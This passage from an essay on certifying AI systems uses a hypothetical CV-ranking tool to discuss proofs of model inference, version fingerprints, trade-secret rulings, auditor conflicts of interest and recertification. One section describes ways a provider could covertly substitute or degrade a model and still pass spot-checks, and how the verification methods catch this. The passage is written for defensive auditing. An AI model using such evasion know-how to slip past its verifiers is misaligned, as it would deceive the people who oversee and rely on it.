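*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is close to what a certifier needs, because it proves how well a committed model performs on inputs an auditor picks. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the operations it covers took 131 seconds. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for this model, but the platform could reuse the commitment until it changed the weights.

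In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a given response. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system and gives figures for both:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
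| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB per request |
| Hides the weights? | No | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a response as to compute it, and a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). These overheads are a heavy burden for everyday traffic, but a certifier needs proofs only for a test. One graphics processor could prove all 1,300 scores in a little over three hours if the ranker were a large language model, each CV fitted into FlashProve's 1,024-token window, and each score were a single token.

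Sable would be the wrong choice for a model whose weights are secret, because each proof reveals a little about them. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Proving how a model was trained still takes far more computing time. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 10,000 steps would take between two and four weeks to prove. A site visit would be a better way for a certifier to check whether the platform left applicants' sex out of the training data.

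Proofs remove the need to trust the platform's account of the test, but people still have to trust that someone translated the ranker into equations correctly and that the software has no serious errors. FlashProve's designers checked the protocol's security by computer, but they only tested the programs that carry it out.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A cryptographic proof of the 0.75 ratio would be just as valid if the certifier had chosen 1,300 unrealistic CVs, so it cannot show whether the test CVs resemble those of real applicants. The certifier has to establish that by sampling, as before, and should publish how it drew the sample.

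A proof also doesn't establish which model employers get. The platform could commit to a carefully balanced version 3, prove its result and keep selling version 2. A deployment error would have the same effect, even with no intent to deceive. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways an AI provider might save money that its customers can't see, such as switching to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, compressing the weights, shortening the input or reusing an old answer.

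A version fingerprint is the simplest safeguard. The platform's software computes the fingerprint of whatever it loads, and the certifier compares it with the one on the certificate. The fingerprint should cover everything that affects the order of the list, including the program that reads CVs, any instructions given to a language model and any rules that reorder candidates after scoring. Otherwise the weights could match while a new rule moved some employers' favoured candidates to the top. But if the platform's server reports the fingerprint, the certifier still has to trust the platform. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the live model in secure hardware too. The hardware would load only a model with the right fingerprint and would sign every answer.

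The certifier can also compare the committed model with live decisions. It collects CVs and scores from employers, because the platform could alter its own records. It then picks some CVs at random and asks the platform to prove that version 3 gives each one the score the employer received. The platform must not know in advance which CVs the certifier will pick. If another model handled 5% of the CVs, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those CVs about 95% of the time.

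A mismatch can occur without cheating, because proof systems work with whole numbers while most AI models use rounded decimals. The proof therefore usually concerns a slightly different copy of the model. On ordinary text, Solberg's copy of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A certifier could require the platform to deploy the whole-number copy. In Solberg's tests, this copy generated text as fast as a standard compressed version for one user, but at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32 requests at once.

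Song instead checks random parts of the original calculation, allowing for rounding. The checks are designed to catch wholesale substitution. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation on every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires more than six times as many checks, and the resources needed for the proof rise roughly in proportion.

If the certifier is allowed to keep a copy of the model, it can use checks that need less computation. *TOPLOC* records compact traces of a model's internal calculations as it answers. In its tests, these traces exposed every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But checking the traces requires rerunning the calculations on the model, so this method works best when the certifier already has secure access to it.

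### What the courts have decided

*Transparencia algorítmica y derechos de propiedad intelectual* (Azuaje Pirela and Ordelin Font, 2026) compares five court cases in which demands for transparency conflicted with claims of secrecy. In the oldest, from 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence based partly on a risk score, although the company behind the score had not told the defendant or the court how it weighed the factors. Two European rulings from 2025 gave secrecy less weight.

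In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check had found them not creditworthy enough. The credit company argued that trade secrets excused it from explaining further. The EU Court of Justice ruled that EU data protection law entitled the person to a clear explanation of the logic applied, and that a trade secret does not justify a blanket refusal. A company that claims one must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

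A certifier can use the same separation between an inspector and the public. Ms Jones would be entitled to understand why she scored 41, and a judge might see the weights to settle a dispute, without either of them publishing anything. Her right to an explanation depends on the decision being automated and having legal or similarly serious effects. The platform would say that a recruiter makes the decision, but an applicant in 300th place could answer that no recruiter ever read her CV.

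The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specifications and test results but not to the code, and two courts agreed. In September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to provide the code. It held that intellectual property was a legitimate but not absolute ground for withholding information, and that the public interest in knowing how the program decided on a social benefit was greater in this case.

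BOSCO has limited bearing on private platforms. The government owned the program and was not selling it in competition with anyone, which the court thought greatly weakened the case for protection. The CV ranker is a commercial product, so its owner would have a stronger argument for keeping the code private.

### Are secrecy claims broader than the secret?

Critics of secrecy argue that companies often use the word "algorithm" to cover much more than the part that gives them an advantage. Azuaje Pirela and Ordelin Font conclude that intellectual property should never block access automatically, and that, especially in the public sector, the harm from disclosure should be real and proven. They also cite a view that the conflict between transparency and intellectual property is largely imaginary, because accountability requires an explanation of results, not the rules that produced them. They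 don't go that far, and think the conflict depends on how much transparency a situation calls for.

A single claim of secrecy covering the whole CV ranker would be too broad. The exact weights are a plausible trade secret. The list of inputs is a weaker one, because a rival can guess most of it from the application form. The selection rates for men and women would not help anyone build a ranker. Publishing them might embarrass the platform or help someone sue it, but those reasons for withholding them are separate from trade secrecy.

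Some companies are reluctant even to admit that they use an algorithm. In another of the five cases, a trade union asked the call-centre company Foundever Spain about algorithms that affected its staff, and the company replied that it used none. The trial revealed that the company had used an algorithmic tool to distribute days off since 2024, and the court found that it had violated the union's rights.

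One serious reply from suppliers is that individually harmless disclosures can together reveal a trade secret. If the platform told every applicant how many points they lost for each factor, a rival could collect a few hundred notices and estimate the weights. The platform can reduce this risk by naming the main factors and whether each raised or lowered the score, without giving the points. Ms Jones needs to know that the gap lowered her score, but she doesn't need to know that it did so by ten points.

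Suppliers also worry that applicants will game disclosed factors, but the risk depends on the factor. If applicants learn that the ranker rewards a certain keyword, they will add it whether or not they have the skill, and the scores will become less useful. Employment gaps are harder to game, because applicants can hide one only by lying about dates, which an employer can check. If applicants can easily exploit a disclosed factor, the ranker probably assessed candidates poorly even before the disclosure.

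The certifier's staff might also leak something or go to work for a rival. Casper and colleagues reply that suppliers already run this risk with their own engineers, whom competitors regularly try to hire. The comparison is fair for a single inspector, but a certifier that examines several competing rankers collects secrets from all of them. The platform could reasonably ask the certifier to keep the teams that examine each ranker separate.

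Google made a more sweeping objection in 2021, when it lobbied the EU on its AI law. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It holds for the selection ratio, which nobody could work out by reading code, but not for a rule that applies only to one employer's vacancies. A random test could easily miss such a rule, while someone reading the code might spot it in minutes.

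The certifier should make the platform claim secrecy item by item, stating whom it is withholding each item from and what that person could do with it. California similarly requires developers to justify what they redact from published safety documents. If the platform won't let the certifier examine something that a criterion depends on, even in a locked room or through a proof, the certifier should record that criterion as unmet.

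## Keeping the certifier independent and competent

A certifier that marks a criterion as unmet may lose a customer, because the platform chose the certifier, pays its fee and can hire another next year. Suppose two certifiers charge the same to assess the CV ranker, but one runs its own fairness test and the other accepts the platform's figures. A platform with a fair ranker might be happy with either, but one with an unfair ranker will prefer the second. The second certifier also spends less on each assessment.

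This can happen without bribery. Staff at the stricter certifier will notice which refusals lead clients not to renew. They may then start to settle doubtful cases in the platform's favour, such as whether Ms Jones can understand "employment continuity".

### How false passes change what a certificate is worth

Suppose 100 platforms apply for a certificate and 60 of them meet the criteria. The certifier passes 95% of those 60, or 57. How much a buyer can rely on the certificate then depends on how many of the other 40 get a false pass:

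| Certifier | Sound systems passed | Unsound systems passed | Certificates | Chance that a certified system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (20% false passes) | 57 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 65 | 57/65 = 0.88 |
| Lenient (60% false passes) | 57 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 81 | 57/81 = 0.70 |
| Passes everyone | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100 | 60/100 = 0.60 |

A buyer who knew only that a platform had applied would put the chance at 0.60, so the last certifier's work gives the buyer no extra information. The lenient certifier's work still gives a little, and it issues a quarter more certificates than the strict one, so it has a quarter more renewals to charge for.

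The table assumes that each platform applies for certification only once. If a platform that fails can try two more certifiers without disclosing its failures, and each is as strict as the first and makes independent mistakes, 49% of the unsound systems will eventually get a certificate (1 − 0.8³). The chance that a certified system is sound then falls from 0.88 to 0.75.

A certificate's value also depends on who applies. Imagine a market of 200 platforms, 120 of them sound. Only half of the sound ones apply, but all 80 unsound ones do because they need a seal most. The lenient certifier passes 57 sound platforms and 48 unsound ones. A certified platform is now sound with probability 0.54 and an uncertified one with probability 0.66, so a buyer would do better to choose an uncertified platform. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the applicants it should screen out.

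### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on conflicts of interest when companies pay their own auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant picks and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure the plant's air and water pollution.

The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

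Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
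3. Engineering colleges re-checked 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the same colleges also re-checked some of the plants that had been audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, audits showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than re-checks did. The new rules cut that excess by 23 points, or about 80%.

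If we assume that auditors rarely reported a clean reading as dirty, we can roughly convert these results into the terms of the table above. Under the old rules, auditors passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit, and under the new rules about 14%. Readings that auditors reported as compliant were in fact compliant about 66% of the time under the old rules and 92% under the new.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes hardest. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

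Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the incentive pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but they did not randomise that change separately.

How well the Gujarat evidence applies to AI depends on the criterion. A second tester can remeasure the CV ranker's selection ratio, much as a college can remeasure a plant's smoke, but two honest assessors may disagree about whether a notice is clear. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and its regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas a platform in a voluntary scheme can switch to another scheme if it dislikes its assigned certifier. Licences, required degrees and rotation did little good as long as the plants chose and paid their auditors, and this finding probably applies best to AI.

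### Certified websites

Website seals are closer to today's AI schemes, because certification was voluntary and relied heavily on what applicants reported about themselves. TRUSTe issued the best-known seal in the 2000s. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with other sites among roughly half a million of the web's most popular. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. The company's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

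Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Complex sites have more ways to fail, but sites with the seal still did worse when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads.

The share of TRUSTe members rated untrustworthy rose from zero of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no test results from earlier years and applied each site's later rating throughout, so the rise reflects which sites joined rather than any change in members' behavior. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so less trustworthy members can benefit for years from the first members' reputation. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

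TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. A refusal rate does little to defend a certifier unless we know how many applicants deserved refusal. A certifier that refused only 12 of the 100 platforms in the table would pass at least 28 of the 40 unsound ones.

A better defence would have been that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe looked for different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have complied, in which case the fault lay in the rules rather than the checking.

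A rival seal, BBBOnLine's privacy programme, examined applicants in more detail. Of its 287 sites, 3 (1%) failed, so few that the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. The checks were slow, and a backlog built up. The programme had issued just 631 certificates when it closed to new applicants.

A buyer should therefore not judge an AI scheme by the reputable companies that joined it first. The exact figures are unlikely to apply to AI schemes, partly because an employer buying a ranker can demand the assessment file, whereas website visitors saw only a seal. But hiring software has no equivalent of SiteAdvisor, so a similar decline could go unnoticed for longer.

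### Ratings and audits in finance

Companies that issue bonds often pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In a second study, Griffin and Tang examined a single agency's ratings of CDOs, which are bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades.

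Credit rating has almost the same payment conflict as AI certification. But researchers can check credit ratings against whether borrowers later repay or default, while no comparable event reveals when a certified ranking system puts good candidates far down the list.

Financial auditors also have a public inspector, which in the US is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but they still fail. According to *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws*, a 2025 report by US senators bluntly criticised KPMG's role in the bank failures of 2023. The article adds that KPMG had recently admitted to cheating in its own supervisory inspections and paid record penalties. Inspections work only if firms can't prepare for them, so anyone who re-checks AI certifiers should keep the choice of files secret until the last moment.

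### The allegations against Delve

A dispute in 2026 was about who really writes an auditor's conclusions. Delve, a US start-up, sells software that uses AI agents to collect evidence for security reports such as SOC 2. It promised to do in days what usually takes weeks or months. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that one of Delve's founders said in January that it had over 1,000 customers.

In March, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company of the same name faked evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without real checks. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were Indian firms operating through American shell companies.

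Delve's founders deny the allegations. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), they replied that the posts came from "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. A timeline from Infinity Compliance reports that Delve described itself as a platform that connects customers with independent auditors, said it had never signed an audit report, and compared its role to that of tax software. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory in April, which one founder described as "parting ways".

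The accusations are anonymous, and an investor may drop a company for many reasons, so none of this proves fraud. The reports at issue covered data security, not AI transparency. But even if Delve describes its role accurately, when one company's software gathers the evidence and also connects the client with the auditor, a buyer needs to know what the auditor did independently. An employer who receives such a report can ask the person who signed it which tests they ran, when they received the evidence and when they wrote their conclusions. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

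### Separating advice from assessment

A certifier that assesses notices it helped the platform design would be assessing its own work. Desai makes this point about firms that evaluate AI safety controls in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and so gains from stricter entry rules, but the argument is sound.

Separating assessment from advice costs money, because the platform has to pay two firms to learn how the ranker works. It can also make assessors reluctant to share useful information. An assessor can still report findings, such as that 11 of 20 jobseekers misread the notice, and leave someone else to rewrite the notice.

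Other business ties can create the same conflict. US securities rules require a company's auditor to be independent in fact and in appearance. The SEC's *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work* explains that the agency considers all relationships between auditor and client, including those unrelated to the audit. By that test, a certifier that also sells insurance to the platform, or hopes to sell it consultancy next year, has a conflict even if different staff do the work.

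### Changing who chooses and who pays

Random assignment stops certifiers from benefiting from a reputation for leniency, because the platform can no longer choose a lenient one. It works only if the scheme owner controls the whole list of certifiers and buyers insist on that particular scheme. It may also give the platform a certifier who knows medical software well but has never assessed a hiring tool. The scheme owner can reduce this problem by drawing at random from the certifiers qualified for that type of system, if there are enough of them.

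With pooled fees, every applicant pays the scheme owner, which pays the certifier a fixed amount whatever the result. That amount must be enough to cover honest work. In Gujarat, the flat fee was almost twice what plants had been paying, and research funds covered it. An AI scheme would have to raise the money from applicants, which could keep small companies out.

Both changes also shift power to the scheme owner. An owner that earns more when more platforms are certified may set easy criteria or favour lenient certifiers, so its income should not depend on how many platforms pass.

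A cheaper reform is to make the platform pay in full before it learns the verdict. Credit rating agencies agreed to charge upfront in a 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general. Upfront payment stops the platform from withholding the fee after a bad result, but the platform can still hire a different certifier next time.

### Re-checks and penalties

Re-checks deter a certifier only if the penalty for being caught is large enough. Suppose a false pass would earn it €10,000 in future fees from a grateful platform, and the scheme owner re-checks one certificate in five. If every re-check of a false pass exposes it, the penalty has to exceed €50,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If only half of them do, it has to exceed €100,000. Losing the right to certify would cost most firms more than that. A certifier that issues many false passes is also unlikely to escape for long.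 The chance that none of ten false passes is re-checked is about 11%.

The re-checker has to allow for chance. The fairness test of 1,300 applicants found a selection ratio of 0.75, but a second honest test of the same size on new applicants could easily give anything between about 0.57 and 0.98. Running the original CVs through the same version again is a better first check, because a conventional ranker should return exactly the same scores and any difference needs an explanation. New samples are more useful for comparing certifiers. If one certifier's ratios average 0.1 higher than the re-checker's across thirty systems, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The Gujarat accuracy pay likewise depended on an average across pollutants, not on a single reading.

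Re-checking one certificate in five in full would add roughly 20% to the cost of assessment, or less if the re-checker repeats only the tests. The re-checker also has to be independent. The engineering colleges were suitable because they never competed for business from the plants whose readings they re-checked. University laboratories could do this for AI if they don't depend on the suppliers of the certified systems for research money.

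### Liability and published refusals

A certifier might be more careful if people harmed by a false pass could sue it. Edelman proposes liability for negligence in the worst cases and notes that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates. Claims against credit rating agencies and financial auditors have had mixed results.

Liability raises fees, because certifiers need insurance. It may also lead them to write certificates too narrow for anyone to sue over, or to avoid unusual systems. It helps jobseekers least, because an applicant the ranker placed 300th would first have to learn that a certificate existed and then prove that the certifier's mistake had harmed them.

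Publishing refusals discourages platforms from trying one certifier after another, because an employer who can see that two certifiers turned the ranker down will ask what persuaded the third. But platforms with fixable problems may not apply, for fear of a public failure. Certifiers could also let an applicant withdraw the day before a refusal, so the register would need to include withdrawals. If publication deters too many applicants, the scheme owner could publish only the number of passes, refusals and withdrawals for each certifier, and require applicants to tell each new certifier about earlier attempts.

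A scheme can also publish complaints and the certifier's own mistakes. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints about its members and did not require a single change as a result. Anyone relying on the seal would have found that record useful. In the US, the PCAOB's (2026) report on the accounting firm Deloitte has separate sections on audits with unsupported opinions and on independence. A scheme owner could publish the same kind of report on each of its certifiers. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (RTAU, 2023), a UK government study of certification in other industries, found that credible schemes explain how they assess applicants and openly communicate the results. It also warned that such openness can conflict with keeping certification cheap.

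### What the standards require of certifiers

ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services, so it would apply to a certificate for the CV ranker. Its 2012 edition has several rules on independence:

- The certifier must keep looking for risks to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them.
- It may not design or supply the products it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients.
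- Someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the final decision.
- People who advised on a product may not review it or decide on it for a set period, often two years.
- The people and groups with an interest in certification must have a balanced say in safeguarding impartiality, so that no single interest dominates.
- The certifier must have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities.

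A body that helps applicants to close gaps before certifying them, as AIUC does, would probably have to hand that work to someone else.

ISO/IEC 42006 applies to certifiers that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which has similar rules on consultancy and on who makes the certification decision. The newer standard adds requirements specific to AI. The people who carry out and review an audit must understand AI systems and the harm they can cause, and the certifier must allow enough time for the size of the organisation and the complexity of its AI.

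None of these standards prevents the applicant from choosing and paying the certifier. They try to manage the resulting conflict of interest within the certifier, mainly by having someone other than the assessor make the certification decision. This helps when an assessor has grown too friendly with the client, but both people still work for a certifier that wants the client to renew.

Accreditation adds an outside check on whether the certifier follows the rules. Accreditation bodies typically read a sample of the certifier's files and watch some assessments. Because the certifier pays for this, the accreditation body has a payment conflict like the certifier's own. The conflict is weaker where a country has only one national accreditation body and the certifier cannot easily switch to another. Accreditation also takes time and money, which a large firm can spread over more clients than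 a small specialist can.

### Finding people who can do the work

An independent assessor may still lack the skill to find problems. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, and professional auditors are used to testing controls and evidence, but Desai argues that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

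The AI auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. For the CV ranker, that would mean at least a machine-learning engineer, a statistician, a security tester and someone who understands how employers select staff. The team also needs someone who knows discrimination law and someone who can interview staff and follow records. One person may cover two of these roles but is unlikely to cover all of them.

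Qualifications are an imperfect guide to competence in such a new field, so a scheme owner should test assessors directly. It could give each team an invented file with known faults, such as logs showing that most applicants never received a notice, and count how many faults the team finds. If two teams reach different verdicts on the same file, the scheme owner also learns which criteria need rewriting.

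The shortage of qualified people makes independence harder. If only five firms can assess hiring software and three have advised the platform, only two are left for random assignment. Many of the best assessors will have worked for AI developers and may hope to do so again. A scheme can make them wait a year or two before assessing a former employer or joining a company they have assessed, but the longer the wait, the fewer people will take the job. California's law on AI auditors has its own rules on fees and employment.

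Assessors also learn most by spending time with the people who built the system, which makes it harder to fail their work. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. But when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, Chiodo warned that those who get a desk and join the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects disputes over redactions to be political and commercial.

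For the CV ranker, a few intensive visits can give the certifier most of the benefit. The certifier can send different people the following year and have someone who has never met the platform's staff make the decision.

Even skilled, independent assessors need to be asked to assess the right things. The platform could hire a strict certifier but ask it to assess only the privacy notice. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system can protect AI companies more than people, and cites New York City's audits of hiring tools as too narrow to change what employers do.

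### When a trade association certifies its own sector

A trade association that certifies companies in its own sector may have a stronger conflict of interest than an ordinary certifier. If it refuses a member, it risks losing the member's annual dues as well as the certification fee. A public refusal also works against its job of promoting the sector. Its largest members may sit on the board that approves the criteria, and they could make the criteria easy for everyone or write them so that their own products pass and a newcomer's fail. These concerns apply to Adigital, which both runs its certification scheme and decides who passes, but they are not evidence that it has passed anyone it should have refused.

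Associations can reasonably reply that they understand their sector's products and know where companies cut corners, which matters when qualified assessors are scarce. They also expect to outlast any single product. If one certified ranking system turns out to discriminate, buyers may doubt every member's certificate, so careful members have a reason to insist on strict checks.

The website study gives this reply some support. BBBOnLine belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a business association, and required applicants to be members of a local branch in good standing. Edelman credits BBBOnLine's better results partly to a tradition of self-regulation and to local evaluators who were close enough to the applicants to judge them. But the Bureau also had a reliability seal with about 50,000 members, whom it examined less closely, and they were somewhat less trustworthy than the members of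 its privacy seal. TRUSTe also began with the backing of reputable companies that wanted an alternative to government regulation, but their reputations did not keep its standards up.

Reputation is a weak check in hiring, because employers rarely find out about a ranker's mistakes. The argument that the association knows the sector is stronger, but it mainly supports having the association help write the criteria and train assessors. Outside certifiers can make the certification decisions, and jobseekers' representatives can sit on the committee that sets the criteria.

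If an association insists on deciding for itself, an employer should ask whether the certified company is a member, what share of the association's income the company provides, who made the decision and how many applicants the association has refused. If the association has had twenty applicants and refused none, the employer should ask to see the test results before giving the certificate much weight.

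## Keeping a certificate true, and reading one

A certificate can be correct on the day the certifier issues it and false six months later without looking any different. The platform may have updated the model, different people may be applying, an employer may be using the ranker for a new kind of job, or staff may have stopped following the procedure the certifier checked.

### One year of changes to the CV ranker

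Suppose the platform corrects the faults that the earlier tests found, and in January a certifier certifies version 4 of the CV ranker for warehouse jobs and English-language CVs. Among other things, the criteria require that the selection rate for women be at least 80% of the rate for men, that every applicant receive a notice of the main factors within seven days, and that a named director answer for errors. The rest of the year goes like this:

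| Month | What changes | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| February | The platform patches its servers, and the same CVs still get the same scores | It stands |
| March | The recruiter's page shows ten CVs instead of twenty | It stands while the certifier reanalyses the scores it has |
| April | Version 5, trained on another year of hiring decisions, is ready | It covers version 5 only after a retest |
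| June | Many more women apply after a career break | Retest, and suspend if the ratio is too low |
| August | A hospital starts using the ranker for nursing posts | It stands, but only for warehouse jobs |
| September | Support staff switch off the notices for one large employer | Suspend |
| October | The director who answers for errors leaves | It stands for 30 days while the platform appoints a successor |
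| November | Another company updates the language model that extracts work histories from the CVs | Retest |

A suspended certificate is invalid until the platform fixes the fault. Withdrawal ends the certificate, and the platform has to apply again.

The change in March could put women at a disadvantage even though it alters no scores. Recruiters may stop at the end of the first page, and a ranker that puts enough women in the top twenty may still put too few in the top ten. The certifier can check this with little work from the old test results. Version 5 needs new tests of its rankings, its notices and its reading of CVs, but not another interview with the director. If the platform sends version 5 to the certifier before release, employers never have to run an uncertified version.

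The change in June is harder to notice because the platform has changed nothing. Suppose an applicant counts as selected if the score is above 60, and the ranker selects 45% of applicants without an employment gap and 15% of those with one. In January, 20% of the women and 10% of the men had gaps, so the ranker selected 39% of women and 42% of men, a ratio of 0.93. By June, half of the women have gaps. The ranker now selects 30% of women and still 42% of men, and the ratio has fallen to 0.71. A version fingerprint would not detect this, because the model is still the one the certifier tested.

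In September, the certifier should suspend the certificate at once, because applicants are going without notices and the platform chose to stop sending them. It can lift the suspension once the platform has resumed the notices and sent the missing ones. If the platform hid the change or stops the notices again, withdrawal is more appropriate. The certifier should also publish the date the notices stopped, not just the date it found out, so that the employer knows which applicants to contact.

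### Ways of keeping up

| Method | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Old certificates that nobody has reviewed | Anything that changes before the expiry date |
| Annual follow-up | Vacant posts and neglected procedures | Faults that come and go between visits |
| Frequent retesting | Changes in the scores, whatever the cause | Weak accountability, and anything outside the tests |
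| Triggers for material change | New versions and uses, before release | Changes in who applies, and changes nobody reports |
| Incident reports | Serious failures that the platform notices | Failures it has not noticed or prefers to hide |
| Complaints | Missing or wrong notices | Unfair patterns that no single applicant can see |

If a fault is equally likely to start at any time, a check every three years finds it after 18 months on average. A yearly check finds it after six months, and a quarterly one, like AIUC-1's, after about six weeks. At 10,000 applicants a month, the faulty ranker would have scored about 180,000, 60,000 or 15,000 people by then. These figures assume the check finds the fault, but a small test may miss it.

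RTAU found that, in other industries, more detailed certificates tend to have shorter useful lives. A finding that the platform has a named director might hold for years, but a selection ratio for version 4 is out of date at the next release. A scheme could therefore give each criterion its own expiry date.

OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a vendor's summary of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, reports that the experts preferred checks after each update and the lay users preferred yearly checks. The CV ranker needs both, because checks after updates would catch version 5 in April but miss the change in applicants in June.

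Triggers work only if the platform reports its changes. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, requires clients to tell the certifier about changes that may affect whether the product still meets the criteria. The certifier can also watch for unreported changes by sending the same few hundred CVs through an ordinary employer's account every week and comparing the scores.

The scheme should publish an address for complaints and a deadline for replies, and someone who took no part in the original assessment should decide the outcome. If Ms Jones complains that her notice names the wrong factor, the certifier can change that factor in her CV and run the CV through the system again. If she is right, the certifier should check a sample of other notices. A fall in complaints is not always good news. When the platform stopped sending notices in September, the people affected were less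 likely to complain because they no longer knew that a system had scored them.

Criteria also go out of date. Cihon and colleagues suggest that an expert body review them periodically, that schemes set aside money for research on how to update them, and that a scheme close automatically if nobody updates its criteria.

I would limit the CV ranker's certificate to a year at most, and add a retest before each release and a quarterly check on recent applicants. The quarterly check can take fairly little work because the logs already contain the scores.

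### When the model belongs to another company

In November, another company updated the language model that the platform uses to extract work histories from CVs. The certificate could now be false, even though the platform's own code did not change and even if the other company announced the update as a minor improvement. A workable definition of a material change is any change that could alter the verdict on any criterion, whoever makes it and however small it looks.

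The scheme owner can turn this definition into a test:

1. The certificate lists every outside model by name and dated version, along with the instructions and settings that the platform uses with it.
2. The certifier keeps a fixed set of CVs and runs each several times before any change, to learn how much the scores normally vary.
3. After a change, it runs the same CVs again and compares the results with limits that the scheme set in advance.
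4. If any result is outside its limit, the certifier repeats the full test for the criteria concerned.

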